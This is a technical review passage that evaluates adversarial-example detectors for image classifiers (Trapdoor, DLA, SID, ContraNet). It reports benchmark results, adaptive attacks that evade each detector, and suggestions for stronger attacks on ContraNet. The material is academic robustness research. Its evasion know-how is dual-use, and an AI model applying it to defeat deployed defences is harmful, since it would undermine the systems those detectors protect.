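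The sum has to discard some information. For simplified classifiers and normally distributed data, Tian and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the two classifiers' outputs differ by a given amount on adversarial images. If the image could be recovered from the transform, the second classifier could in effect reproduce the first, and the bound would drop to zero. The proof covers images altered to fool the first classifier, but not an attacker who targets both.

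Let fᵢ(x) and gᵢ(x) be the raw scores that the first and second classifiers give to class i. (Here g is a classifier, not the detector's score.) The signal that SID uses is the list of differences

S(x) = ( f₁(x) − g₁(x), …, f_K(x) − g_K(x) ),

with ten entries for CIFAR-10. A small network of two dense layers reads this list and sorts the input into one of three groups: adversarial images, unattacked images on which the classifiers agree, and unattacked images on which they disagree. The last two groups both pass. In training, the unattacked images include some with random noise as large as the adversarial changes, so that the network does not learn to reject noise as such.

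An invented example with only two classes, cat and dog, shows what the detector sees.

| | First classifier (cat, dog) | Second classifier (cat, dog) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean picture of a cat | (8, 1) | (7, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Attack on the first classifier only | (3, 6) | (6, 2) | (−3, 4) |
| Attack on both | (3, 6) | (3, 5) | (0, 1) |

When the attack targets only the first classifier, the second still gives "cat" the highest score, and the detector catches the attack from the large differences between the two classifiers' outputs. The attack on both classifiers produces the wrong label while keeping those differences as small as they are for the clean picture.

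SID distinguished adversarial from clean CIFAR-10 images well when the attacks were not designed to evade it. With one classifier, its AUC was between 94.8% and 99.4% for four attacks. With another, it was between 95.6% and 98.3% for three of them but 84.9% for a one-step attack, on which a rival detector reached 99.8%. SID's AUCs were also above 90% on attacks other than the one in its training data.

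Tian and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of SID. Their adaptive attack maximises a joint loss,

L(x′, y) + α · l(x′, adversarial), with ‖x′ − x‖₂ < η,

where L is the classifier's loss for the correct label, l is the detector's loss for the group "adversarial", α is a fixed weight, and η limits the L2 length of the change. They ran it on 1,000 images from each of two datasets that the classifier had labelled correctly. On CIFAR-10 the AUC hardly moved. Across four versions of SID it fell by between 0.2 and 2.7 points, and the strongest version went from 99.8% to 98.3%. Tian and colleagues concluded that SID showed "promising robustness".

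An attack with full access to a detector should do more damage than that, unless the detector is very strong or the attack very weak. For this experiment, the paper reports neither the value of α nor the share of attacked images that were misclassified, so we can't tell which was the case. If α was too small, the attack would have done little to evade the detector and left the AUC unchanged.

Bryniarski and colleagues again used the designers' code and trained models. SID as supplied rejected 6% of all inputs before they reset its threshold.

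| SID: robust accuracy | ε = 0.01, FPR 5% | ε = 0.01, FPR 50% | ε = 8/255, FPR 5% | ε = 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | 6.9% | 23.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Selective PGD | 8.9% | 50.9% | 0% | 11.4% |

The two attacks differ by at most two points at an FPR of 5%, but by 27.5 points at an FPR of 50% with the smaller budget. In that second setting, SID would have seemed equal to random rejection if tested only with Selective PGD, but it does much worse under Orthogonal PGD. To pass at this threshold, an altered image must get a lower detector score than half of all clean images. An attacker has to lower the score a long way while keeping the image misclassified, which may be why removing the conflict between the two gradients helps so much here.

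SID failed because its two classifiers are not different enough to prevent a single image from fooling both. The wavelet transform is linear and the second classifier is an ordinary network, so gradients pass through the whole system. Attacking SID is much like making two classifiers both give the wrong label with similar scores.

The third group in SID's training may make the attack even easier. To avoid rejecting too many clean inputs, the detector has to accept unattacked images on which the classifiers disagree, so it cannot reject an image for disagreement alone. An attacker therefore does not need to make the two classifiers agree if their differences resemble those that occur naturally.

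### The original figures beside the 2021 results

For each detector, Bryniarski and colleagues compare their own results with an attack success rate they attribute to the original evaluation. The two differ sharply at ε = 0.01 and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| Detector | Success rate attributed to the original evaluation | Better of the two attacks in 2021 | Confirmed by the designers? |
|---|---|---|---|
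| Trapdoor | 2% | 100% | yes |
| DLA | at most 13% | 83.0% | yes |
| SID | at most 9% | 93.1% | no confirmation reported |

The new figures are better supported than the old ones, which do not come from tests at these settings. For Trapdoor, Shan and colleagues limited their L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10 to 8/255, not 0.01. The six attacks that ignored the detector got past it 0% to 6% of the time, averaging about 3%, close to the 2% in the table. The final version of the Trapdoor paper also includes the oracle signature attack, which succeeded almost 90% of the time on MNIST, but the 2% figure does not include that attack.

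For DLA, the 13% matches the miss rates that Sperl and colleagues published in 2019 for some attacks, but they reported 28% for the Carlini and Wagner attack. Their alarm models also rejected at least 16% of clean images, more than three times the 5% used in the comparison, and would have missed more attacks at an FPR of 5%. The 13% also leaves out their own adaptive attack, which succeeded 84.1% of the time with no fixed limit on perturbation size. The 2021 result mainly adds to that evaluation by showing that an attacker could succeed about as often with far smaller perturbations.

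The 9% for SID is the hardest figure to trace because Tian and colleagues compare detectors by AUC, and the same AUC can correspond to many different success rates at an FPR of 5%.

So the jump from 2% to 100%, for example, reflects changes in the budget and the way of counting as well as a change of attacker, and can't be attributed to Orthogonal PGD alone. The 2021 experiments measure its effect most fairly because they hold the budget and threshold fixed. In those experiments, the clearest contrast is between the one-step attack on Trapdoor and the adaptive attacks.

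None of the three original evaluations included a strong adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 with a fixed L∞ budget and a fixed false-positive rate. Shan and colleagues fixed the false-positive rate at 5%, but tested attacks that avoid the signature only on MNIST. Sperl and colleagues attacked the classifier and detector together on CIFAR-10, but with few steps and no limit on perturbation size. Tian and colleagues limited the perturbation size, but reported only how well SID separated attacked from clean images overall.

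Bryniarski and colleagues do not say that Tian and colleagues checked the adversarial images for SID, so the evidence that SID was broken comes from running the attacks on the designers' code and models. This makes a mistake less likely than with a detector rebuilt from scratch, and both attacks gave similar results at an FPR of 5%.

By 2022 other researchers accepted that the three detectors had been broken. Yang and colleagues wrote that Orthogonal PGD had cut the robust accuracy of several previously unbroken defences to nearly zero in the worst case. That is accurate at a perturbation size of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, where all three detectors scored 0%, but not in every setting, since DLA did better at the smaller perturbation size. Yang and colleagues attributed the failures to the detectors' reliance on the classifier's internal features. A classifier maps some nearly identical images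 to very different features, and they thought it nearly impossible to find and model every such flaw from the features alone. Their own detector, ContraNet, compares images instead.

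## ContraNet: comparing an image with a reconstruction from its predicted label

ContraNet is designed to detect a mismatch between what an image shows and the label the classifier gives it. It generates a new image from the input and its predicted label, and rejects the input if the two images differ too much.

ContraNet began as half of *MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021). The other half, a simple noise meter, was meant to catch large changes to an image, while ContraNet caught small ones. In the 2022 version, ContraNet works alone and has to handle changes of every size.

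### From a label back to an image

ContraNet processes an input x in four steps.

1. The classifier predicts a label f(x).
2. An encoder E reduces x to 80 numbers, E(x), which describe low-level features such as colours and textures.
3. A generator G draws a new image from those numbers and the predicted label: x̂ = G(E(x), f(x)).
4. Three tests, called rejectors, examine x̂. If any of them fails, the detector rejects x.

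A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, about 38 times as many as the encoder keeps, so the generator has to take much of the object's appearance from the label.

The training encourages this. Yang and colleagues train the encoder and generator together on clean images with their correct labels, and penalise any difference between x and x̂. Another penalty keeps the 80 numbers close to a standard normal distribution, which limits how much detail they can carry. The label enters the generator at many layers, where it sets the mean and spread of the activations, so the network can't easily ignore it. A separate network also learns to tell real images from generated ones, given the label, and the generator learns to fool it. (The name for this arrangement is a conditional generative adversarial network.)

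Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a white ship on blue water so that the classifier labels it "horse". The encoder still passes on the blues and whites, but training paired the label "horse" only with the colours and textures of horse pictures. The generator may therefore produce a horse in odd colours or an unrecognisable blur, neither of which looks like the ship. Yang and colleagues demonstrate the effect by reconstructing the same traffic signs under several labels. The generator closely copies a sign when given the correct label, but produces an image that matches the label rather than the sign when given a wrong one.

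### The three rejectors

The deep metric model is a network trained to classify whether x and x̂ show the same thing. It has two feature extractors, one trained on real images and one on generated ones, and a small three-layer network that classifies the pair from their combined 2,560 features. Each training pair contains a clean image and a reconstruction, and is labelled as matching if the reconstruction was generated from the correct label and as non-matching if it was generated from a wrong one. Yang and colleagues also add PGD examples to the training data, so the model is trained on one type of attack even though they describe ContraNet as making no assumptions about attack type.

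Structural similarity (SSIM) is a fixed formula that needs no training. For two small patches a and b at the same place in the two images, it is

SSIM(a, b) = (2μₐμ_b + c₁)(2σₐ_b + c₂) / ( (μₐ² + μ_b² + c₁)(σₐ² + σ_b² + c₂) ),

where μ is a patch's mean brightness, σ² its variance, σₐ_b the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The average over all patches is 1 for identical images and lower for images whose light and dark areas fall in different places. ContraNet rejects an input whose SSIM with its reconstruction is too low.

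The discriminator receives only the reconstruction and the label. When the label doesn't match the encoded colours and textures, the reconstruction tends to look unrealistic, and the discriminator is trained to give such images low scores. An attacker can influence this score only indirectly, by changing the 80 numbers that the encoder passes to the generator.

Yang and colleagues report that ContraNet uses 4.65 billion operations per CIFAR-10 image, about 17 times as many as the ordinary classifier it protects. It adds proportionally less to a large adversarially trained classifier, which uses 38.78 billion.

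### Attacks that ignore ContraNet

Yang and colleagues first tested untargeted attacks that did not account for the detector. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy against PGD limited to 8/255 was 90.58% at a false-positive rate of 5%. The basic iterative method (BIM) is an older attack similar to PGD but without the random start, and EAD is a variant of Carlini and Wagner's attack that measures distance differently.

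| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, FPR 5% | Robust accuracy, FPR 3% |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 90.58% | 81.59% |
| BIM | 91.45% | 81.29% |
| EAD | 86.55% | 74.09% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 89.49% | 78.35% |

Lowering the FPR by two percentage points roughly doubles the share of successful attacks in every row. On traffic signs, the drop was smaller, from 97.63% to 95.05% for PGD.

The choice of norm made little difference. In a longer preprint, Yang and colleagues limit PGD to an L2 distance of 1 and report 90.23% on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 5%.

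In the main result, ContraNet rejected 92.6% of the PGD images, more than its robust accuracy of 90.58%. Every rejected image should count as a failed attack, so robust accuracy cannot be lower than the rejection rate on the same images. The two figures must come from different ways of counting attacks. Perhaps the robust accuracy figure leaves out rejected images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

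ContraNet did better than the four other detectors in this test. The best of those four against PGD was MagNet, which reached 74.12%. Trapdoor reached only 58.55%, although Shan and colleagues had reported that it caught every PGD image on CIFAR-10. The two Trapdoor results come from different experiments, since Yang and colleagues used untargeted attacks and had converted some of the older defences to another software library.

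### Attacks on the whole system

Yang and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could run a gradient attack through the classifier and ContraNet together, because only the predicted label connects them and choosing the label with the highest score (the argmax operation) has no useful gradient. They also tried one-step attacks on ContraNet alone, using traffic signs. The reconstruction still looked like the assigned label after changes of up to 0.1 to the image or up to 0.3 to the encoder's output. They concluded that a successful adaptive attack was "rather difficult, if not impossible".

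But a targeted attacker can bypass the argmax by choosing the label t in advance and giving it to the generator directly. Gradients can then flow from each rejector through the generator and encoder to the image. Once the classifier also predicts t, the real system computes the same thing as the attacker's version. The one-step tests were also weak because they checked whether the reconstruction still looked like the assigned label to a person, whereas an attacker only needs the rejectors to accept it.

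By 2022, Yang and colleagues had dropped this argument and were attacking the whole system on CIFAR-10 with targeted gradient methods. They ran Orthogonal PGD for 1,000 steps with two versions of the detector's loss. One combined all the terms,

ℓ₂ + SSIM + L_metric + L_disc,

where ℓ₂ is the Euclidean distance between the input and its reconstruction, the SSIM term penalises low structural similarity, and the last two are the losses for the deep metric model and the discriminator. The other version used L_metric alone. In both cases an attack counted as a success only if the image got the target label and passed all three rejectors.

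| Loss used against ContraNet | ε = 0.01, FPR 5% | ε = 0.01, FPR 50% | ε = 8/255, FPR 5% | ε = 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 85.4% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 83.0% |
| Deep metric model only | 79.3% | 95.7% | 38.1% | 77.9% |

At a perturbation budget of 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, the simpler loss raises the attack success rate from 36.3% to 61.9%. PGD without knowledge of the detector succeeded on 9.4% of images at the same budget and FPR, even though any wrong label counted as a success in that test.

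Even so, these scores are far above those of the four older detectors in Yang and colleagues' comparison. Trapdoor, DLA, SID and SPAM all fell to 0% at 8/255 and an FPR of 5%. At an FPR of 50%, where random rejection would give 50%, ContraNet scored 77.9% and all four older detectors scored below 50% at 8/255. The comparison isn't quite even, because outside researchers attacked the older detectors (SPAM on ImageNet, the others on CIFAR-10), whereas ContraNet's own designers ran the attacks on ContraNet.

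### Why the simpler loss is stronger

For perturbations of 8/255 or less, the deep metric model accounts for nearly all rejections. The other two rejectors already accept most altered images, so an attacker gains almost nothing by improving their scores, and each step toward doing so uses part of a small perturbation budget. Optimizing the ℓ₂ term helps the attacker even less, because that term is part of the generator's training and no rejector tests it.

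Bryniarski and colleagues designed Orthogonal PGD to avoid such waste, but it only separates the classifier's loss from the detector's. If the detector's loss is a sum of several terms, the attack can still waste effort among them.

The loss an attacker uses to search for adversarial images doesn't change which images would succeed, so the difference of 25.6 points measures only how well each search works. Since such a small change to the loss has such a large effect, a better loss might well reduce the remaining 38.1%. An obvious candidate is to apply the rule of Selective PGD to the rejectors, so that each step lowers only the scores of those that still reject the image. The attacker could also keep the best result for each image across all the losses, since the full sum may succeed on some images where the simpler loss fails.

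Selective PGD's results were within 0.4 points of Orthogonal PGD's. Yang and colleagues explain this by the angle between the gradients of the classifier and ContraNet, which was close to 90 degrees. At that angle, the projection removes almost nothing, so the two methods take nearly the same steps.

They also suggest, less convincingly, that these perpendicular gradients explain why it is hard to fool both parts at once. If the gradients are at right angles, a small step against the classifier leaves the detector's score unchanged, which makes the attacker's task easier than if the gradients pointed in opposite directions. The angle is also not unusual, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical absolute cosine of about 0.02. A detector gradient that was mostly noise would also be nearly perpendicular to the classifier's, and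 it would make the detector seem more robust than it is. The attack's 61.9% success rate shows that the gradient contains some useful information, but not how much a smoother substitute would add.

Yang and colleagues found that Orthogonal PGD was stronger than their other attacks on ContraNet, although it was weaker than an attack using a plain joint loss when the target was RLT, the detector in *A Few Large Shifts*.

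### The adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack

Yang and colleagues also adapted Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change that works instead of searching within a fixed budget. They minimised

‖x′ − x‖₂ + c · h(x′) + λ · L_ContraNet(x′),

where h measures how far the classifier is from predicting the target label, L_ContraNet is some combination of the detector's terms, and c and λ are weights. The attack ran for 1,000 steps, with nine rounds of adjusting c. It lowered robust accuracy to 55.28% with all the terms included.

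Other combinations gave between 56.09% and 56.37%. Yang and colleagues attribute the narrow range to the small size of the changes, for which they say only the deep metric model matters. But attacking that model alone gave 56.30%, nearly the same as the 56.37% from attacking only the discriminator. The choice between the detector terms would probably have mattered more if they had been guiding the search effectively.

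The result is also hard to interpret as robustness because the attack has no limit on perturbation size. The attacker could replace the input with a clean photograph of the target class, which would normally get the target label and pass the detector. A successful attack therefore exists for practically every image, and 55.28% is how often this search failed to find one. That figure can't be ranked against the 38.1% at 8/255.

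### Adding an adversarially trained classifier

ContraNet's best published scores come from combining it with an adversarially trained classifier. Under Orthogonal PGD aimed at the deep metric model, the combination had the following robust accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Classifier beside ContraNet | ε = 0.01, FPR 5% | ε = 0.01, FPR 50% | ε = 8/255, FPR 5% | ε = 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
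| Ordinary | 79.3% | 95.7% | 38.1% | 77.9% |
| Adversarially trained | 93.7% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 94.7% |

The classifier may account for part of the 89.8%, since it had a robust accuracy of 57.14% under AutoAttack without any detector. If it had resisted the same share of attacks here, 42.86% would have fooled it. Only 10.2% succeeded overall, so ContraNet would have stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that fooled the classifier.

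However, AutoAttack counts any wrong label as a success, while the adaptive attack had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder. If, for example, the targeted attack would have succeeded on only 20% of images without ContraNet, the classifier would account for 80 of the 89.8 points, and ContraNet would have stopped only about half of the attacks that fooled the classifier. Yang and colleagues do not report the targeted attack's success rate against the classifier alone, which would show how much ContraNet contributed.

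AutoAttack, which does not take ContraNet into account, also left the combined system with a robust accuracy of 84.96%, lower than the 89.8% under the adaptive attack. An attacker who knows about ContraNet can always use AutoAttack too, so for an attacker who accepts any wrong label, 84.96% is an upper bound on robust accuracy and 89.8% is too high.

Yang and colleagues ran the same AutoAttack test with three other adversarially trained classifiers. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives ContraNet's detection rate for the attacks that fooled the classifier.

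| Classifier | Alone | With ContraNet | Caught by ContraNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal 2020 | 57.14% | 84.96% | 65% |
| Rebuffi 2021 (smaller) | 57.42% | 82.54% | 59% |
| Rebuffi 2021 (larger) | 57.33% | 83.58% | 62% |
| Sehwag 2020 | 64.46% | 80.33% | 45% |

The classifier that was most robust on its own was the least robust when combined with ContraNet, possibly because attacks that still fool a stronger classifier change the image in more meaningful ways, so it differs less from its reconstruction. The adaptive experiments used only the Gowal classifier, which had the best combined result.

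BEYOND, like ContraNet, gains a lot from adversarial training. At 8/255, its result rose from 13.8% to 94.5% when He and colleagues added an adversarially trained classifier. Because such gains are so large, a table that pairs one detector with an ordinary classifier and another with an adversarially trained one is little help in judging which detector is better.

### From ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.5

Yang and colleagues also attacked ContraNet with an ordinary joint loss at budgets from 0.01 to 0.5. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to half the full scale. Yang and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps with λ = 1 and checked the results with 400 steps.

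Each rejector works best at a different perturbation size. Against attacks not designed to evade the detector, the deep metric model alone caught more than 90% of altered images between ε = 0.03 and 0.07. Its performance fell sharply above 0.1, because the noise had begun to destroy the image and the model had not been trained on such images. The discriminator helped between about 0.1 and 0.2, and SSIM became useful only at larger perturbations.

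An adaptive attacker has to deal with each rejector as it comes into play.

| Budget | Rejector that matters most | Loss that did the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Deep metric model | Deep metric model only |
| Just above 0.1 | Discriminator, as the deep metric model weakens | Deep metric model and discriminator |
| Larger still | SSIM | All three, with or without ℓ₂ |

Above ε = 0.1, the curve for attacks on the deep metric model alone levelled off because larger perturbations did not help them get past the other two rejectors. The loss that is strongest at 8/255 is therefore not the strongest at 0.3, and plotting robust accuracy against ε with a single loss will overstate ContraNet's robustness over part of the range.

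The results depend similarly on the false-positive rate (FPR). At an overall FPR of 5%, Yang and colleagues set the SSIM threshold so leniently that it rejected almost no clean images and few altered ones. When they raised the overall FPR to 8%, SSIM alone caught about 40% of the altered images at ε = 0.2 and 80% at ε = 0.5.

With three thresholds, many different settings give the same overall FPR. A defender worried about changes of 8/255 should set the thresholds so that nearly all the permitted false positives come from the deep metric model, while one worried about changes of 0.5 should allow more from SSIM. Two versions of ContraNet could both reject 5% of clean images and still give very different results at the same ε, so a fair comparison should include how the thresholds divide that 5%.

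Under this attack, ContraNet had higher robust accuracy with the adversarially trained classifier than with the ordinary one at perturbation budgets below about 0.1. At larger budgets, it tended to do better with the ordinary classifier.

### Do successful attacks defeat themselves?

Some attacks with large perturbations do get past ContraNet. Yang and colleagues argue that these attacks must make the image look like the target class. To pass, an altered image must resemble its own reconstruction, which they say always has visible features of that class. If a picture of a ship ends up looking like a horse, a classifier that labels it "horse" has made no mistake. They call this the attack's "self-defeat".

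A self-defeated image is not an adversarial example by the usual definition, because a person no longer sees the original object in it. It still counts as a successful attack in robust accuracy, so if the argument is right, ContraNet's scores at large budgets are too low.

At ε = 0.4 or 0.5, an altered image could plausibly resemble its target class. At 0.5, a pixel value of 0.2 may end up anywhere between 0 and 0.7, so the attacker can erase the original picture and draw much of another one. Yang and colleagues show altered images at ten budgets from 0.01 to 0.5, and features of the target class gradually appear as the budget grows. In one example at ε = 0.4, the target class is cat, and an image made to fool ContraNet and the adversarially trained classifier looks more like a cat than one made with the ordinary classifier. They expected this because the gradients of adversarially trained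 classifiers tend to follow features that people can recognise.

The argument is much weaker at 8/255. A pixel value of 0.2 must stay between 0.17 and 0.23, and changes that small are far too small to turn a ship into a horse. Yet 61.9% of attacks at that budget produced the target label and passed all three rejectors. If most of those images had really changed class, 8/255 would be too large a budget for testing any detector on CIFAR-10.

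The results at 8/255 also cast doubt on the first step of the argument, that an image must really resemble its reconstruction to pass. If that were true, an attack that optimises for resemblance should do best. The attack using all the loss terms does this through SSIM and ℓ₂, but it succeeded on only 36.3% of images. The attack on the deep metric model alone used neither term and succeeded far more often.

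The likely reason is the deep metric model, which compares features that two neural networks extract from the images. Yang and colleagues had blamed the failure of earlier detectors on their reliance on learned features. Although ContraNet generates an image, at small budgets its decision to accept or reject the input still depends mainly on such features. An attacker who can manipulate them does not have to change what the picture shows.

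Self-defeat may still occur in individual cases at small budgets. Yang and colleagues found that many of the altered images that ContraNet missed in tests without an adaptive attacker looked somewhat like their wrong labels. Some CIFAR-10 pictures are already hard to recognise, and a slight change could make them look like another class. But these are selected examples, and the paper does not report how common they are.

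A direct test would be to show people the images that passed the detector, without the classifier's labels, and ask what they see. An attack would count as successful only if most people still named the original object. Repeating the test at perturbation sizes of 8/255, 0.1 and 0.4 would show when the attack starts to defeat itself by changing the object people see. It would also replace an argument based on a few pictures with a measured rate.

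### Similar classes and larger images

ContraNet depends on the generator producing visibly different images for different labels. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, and reconstructions from two of those labels can look similar. Yang and colleagues consider this a minor limitation, because mistaking one breed for another usually does little harm and classes that matter for safety, such as stop signs, should look distinctive.

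This defence suits traffic-sign classifiers better than systems whose purpose is to tell similar things apart, such as medical images or edible and poisonous mushrooms. Even CIFAR-10 has similar classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. An attacker who accepts any wrong label could target the most similar class for each image, and the adaptive results don't measure how well that would work because they use fixed targets.

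The tests on larger images avoided the problem by merging similar ImageNet classes into ten broad ones. On images of 256 by 256 pixels, ContraNet had a robust accuracy of 93.85% against PGD at an FPR of 5%. Yang and colleagues also tried shrinking large images to 32 by 32 pixels before passing them to a version of ContraNet trained on CIFAR-10. This lowered robust accuracy to 86.30% but needed only about 4% of the computation. The attacker ignored the detector in both experiments, so there is no adaptive result for images larger than CIFAR-10's.

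ContraNet also misses image-scaling attacks, which hide one picture inside another so that the hidden picture appears when software shrinks the image. The classifier labels the hidden picture correctly, so ContraNet finds no mismatch. Yang and colleagues exclude these attacks from their tests and point to separate defences against them.

### No independent attack so far

No other research group appears to have published an attack on ContraNet, so its scores under adaptive attack come only from its designers, who tried several attacks and reported the most damaging results. That is better evidence than a single failed attack, but Trapdoor, DLA and SID also looked stronger in their designers' tests than in later tests.

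An outside test of ContraNet should be practical because the designers' laboratory, cure-lab, has released the code and trained models for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs in its *ContraNet* repository. The attack programs let the user choose among eight combinations of the detector's losses, including the deep metric model's loss alone.

The instructions for Orthogonal PGD list 200 or 40 steps, but the paper reports 1,000. Following the instructions may produce a weaker attack than the published one and a higher robust accuracy. A new evaluation should first reproduce the 38.1% at 8/255 with 1,000 steps, then try several starting points for each image and all nine wrong labels. It could also move the altered image's features towards those of a clean image from the target class, an approach that has defeated Trapdoor and a detector based on random noise.

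## How robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows

At a false-positive rate of 5%, ContraNet's robust accuracy falls by more than half between ε = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, and DLA's falls to zero. The detectors and their thresholds are the same at both budgets. The larger budget lets the attacker choose from more altered versions of each image, and for many images at least one of the additional versions fools the classifier and passes the detector.

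### The smallest budget that breaks each image

Fix a classifier f, a detector g and a threshold φ. For an image x with correct label y, let

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖∞ for which f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≤ φ.

A successful altered image of x exists at budget ε if and only if ε ≥ ε*(x), so true robust accuracy at ε is the share of test images for which ε*(x) > ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε in this way. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the same definition for classifiers without a detector.

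True robust accuracy never rises with ε, because an attack that can break an image at one budget can also break it at any larger one. Accuracy drops steeply where many images have a similar ε*(x), the smallest budget that breaks image x. For example, if five images have smallest budgets of 0.004, 0.011, 0.012, 0.013 and 0.040, robust accuracy is 80% at ε = 0.01 and 20% at both ε = 0.015 and ε = 8/255. A stricter detection threshold raises the false-positive rate (FPR) and lets fewer altered images pass, so ε*(x) rises or stays the same. At a fixed ε, true robust accuracy therefore rises or stays the same as the FPR increases.

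If an attack succeeds at some distance, ε*(x) is at most that distance and may be smaller. Measured curves therefore lie on or above the true one, and a poor search can make them rise as the budget grows, as Trapdoor's did at an FPR of 50%. Researchers can prevent such rises by counting every success at a small budget as a success at all larger budgets.

Some attacks search directly for the smallest change that succeeds. Scionis and colleagues run several of these on each image and keep the shortest distance found, which gives the whole curve from one set of runs. Detectors make this harder. Bryniarski and colleagues point out that a search for the smallest change has to balance size against success with a weight λ, which is one reason researchers moved to fixed budgets. With a detector, one can instead do a binary search over budgets, running a fixed-budget attack in each round and halving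 the range. Starting from a range of 0 to 0.1, ten rounds narrow it to a width of about 0.0001. If the attack fails at a budget where a solution exists, the search moves upwards and overestimates ε*(x).

For most images, a tiny perturbation is enough to fool an ordinary classifier without a detector. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD. Its robust accuracy was 40% at a budget of 1/255, 1% at 4/255 and 0% at 8/255. Because nearly every image fell within 4/255, a detector added to such a network has to at least double the smallest budget that works for most images to keep robust accuracy high at 8/255.

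### A linear illustration

How much can a detector raise the smallest budget? The following calculation is this reference's own. Suppose that, close to an image, the classifier and the detector both behave linearly, and write δ = x′ − x for the change. The classifier switches to the wrong label once the image has moved a distance m in the direction u. The detector's score rises fastest in the direction v, and the clean image lies a distance s below the threshold, which is its slack. Both directions have length 1. The attacker needs

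u·δ ≥ m and v·δ ≤ s.

Let c = u·v be the cosine of the angle between the two directions. If c is positive, moving towards the wrong label also raises the detector's score.

Without a detector, the shortest successful change is mu, with length m. It moves the image a distance cm along v. If cm is no more than s, the altered image passes and the detector makes no difference. If cm exceeds s, the shortest change meets both conditions exactly, so that u·δ = m and v·δ = s. Writing δ = au + bv and solving for a and b gives

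a = (m − cs)/(1 − c²) and b = (s − cm)/(1 − c²).

Here b is negative, which means that the attacker adds a step against the detector. The length of the whole change is

‖δ‖₂ = √( (m² − 2cms + s²) / (1 − c²) ).

With m = 1 and no detector, the attacker would need a change of length 1. The detector raises this to the following lengths.

| Slack of the clean image | c = 0.5 | c = 0.76 | c = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
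| s = 0.2 | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.89 |
| s = 0 | 1.15 | 1.54 | 2.29 |
| s = −0.2 | 1.29 | 1.78 | 2.71 |

(The middle column uses the median conflict between gradients that *A Few Large Shifts* measured for one of RLT's two scores. A negative slack means that the detector rejects the clean image itself, as it does for half of all clean images at an FPR of 50%.)

Making the threshold stricter moves an image down a column. At c = 0.9, reducing the slack from 0.2 to zero lengthens the change from 1.89 to 2.29, or by 21%. Raising ε from 0.01 to 8/255 lets the attacker move 3.14 times as far. The attack needs a larger budget to get past the stricter threshold, but this increase in ε is more than enough.

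The same arithmetic explains how a detector's robust accuracy can be 100% at ε = 0.01 and 0% at ε = 8/255. Suppose that, without a detector, the smallest budgets that let an attack succeed on a set of images lie between 0.0045 and 0.0135. A detector that multiplies each of these by 2.29 moves the range to between 0.0103 and 0.0310. The whole range now lies above 0.01 but below 8/255 (about 0.0314), so robust accuracy falls from 100% to 0% between the two budgets, although the detector only slightly more than doubles the perturbation needed for each image.

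One limit of the model is that it measures distance in L2, while the two budgets are in L∞. For a single linear classifier this hardly matters, because Risse and colleagues prove that changing the norm only stretches the curve. With two conditions the stretch is not exactly uniform, but the ratios in the table stay about the same if the entries of u and v are roughly jointly normal. Another limit is that, at zero slack, the delay exceeds 3.14 once c passes about 0.95, as it would for a detector whose gradient almost exactly opposed the attacker's.

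The linear model's most serious limit is that real classifiers and detectors are not linear. Yang and colleagues found that ContraNet's gradient was nearly perpendicular to the classifier's, which makes c close to 0. In the linear model, such a detector would not delay attacks on any clean image that it accepts. Yet ContraNet stopped 38.1% of attacks at 8/255 and an FPR of 5%. Attacks that ignored the detector fooled the accompanying classifier more than 98% of the time. Either ContraNet's score curves sharply enough to block the direct path, or its gradients mislead the attack. The linear model can't distinguish between these explanations.

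### Six defences at two budgets

Researchers have published results at both budgets and both false-positive rates for the four detectors that Bryniarski and colleagues attacked, and for ContraNet. Each cell below gives the lower of the robust accuracies under Selective PGD and Orthogonal PGD. The last row gives the random-rejection baseline.

| Defence | ε = 0.01, FPR 5% | ε = 0.01, FPR 50% | ε = 8/255, FPR 5% | ε = 8/255, FPR 50% |
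|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 0% | 7.0% | 0% | 8.0% |
| DLA | 17.0% | 55.9% | 0% | 13.5% |
| SID | 6.9% | 23.4% | 0% | 1.6% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 46.0% | 0% | 38.0% |
| ContraNet | 79.3% | 95.7% | 38.1% | 77.9% |
| ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier | 93.7% | 99.2% | 89.7% | 94.7% |
| Random rejection | 5% | 50% | 5% | 50% |

The detectors in the table have not been tested equally well. Only ContraNet's designers have attacked it, and the table uses the results from their most damaging loss. SPAM was tested only against Orthogonal PGD because it processes just one image per second. SPAM's results are for ImageNet, where Scionis and colleagues give the usual L∞ budget as 4/255, so its score at 8/255 is for twice the usual budget.

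At ε = 8/255, Trapdoor, DLA, SID and SPAM all do worse than random rejection at false-positive rates of both 5% and 50%. At ε = 0.01, DLA does better than random rejection at both rates, while Trapdoor and SPAM do worse at both. SID does 1.9 points better at 5% but 26.6 points worse at 50%. DLA's advantage may be partly due to its classifier.

At ε = 0.01, the stricter threshold raises DLA's robust accuracy from 17.0% to 55.9%, but its rescaled score slips from 0.13 to 0.12. Random rejection scores 0 on the rescaled measure, so rejecting ten times as many clean images gained DLA nothing beyond what random rejection would give. ContraNet does gain from the stricter threshold at 8/255, where its rescaled score rises from 0.35 to 0.56.

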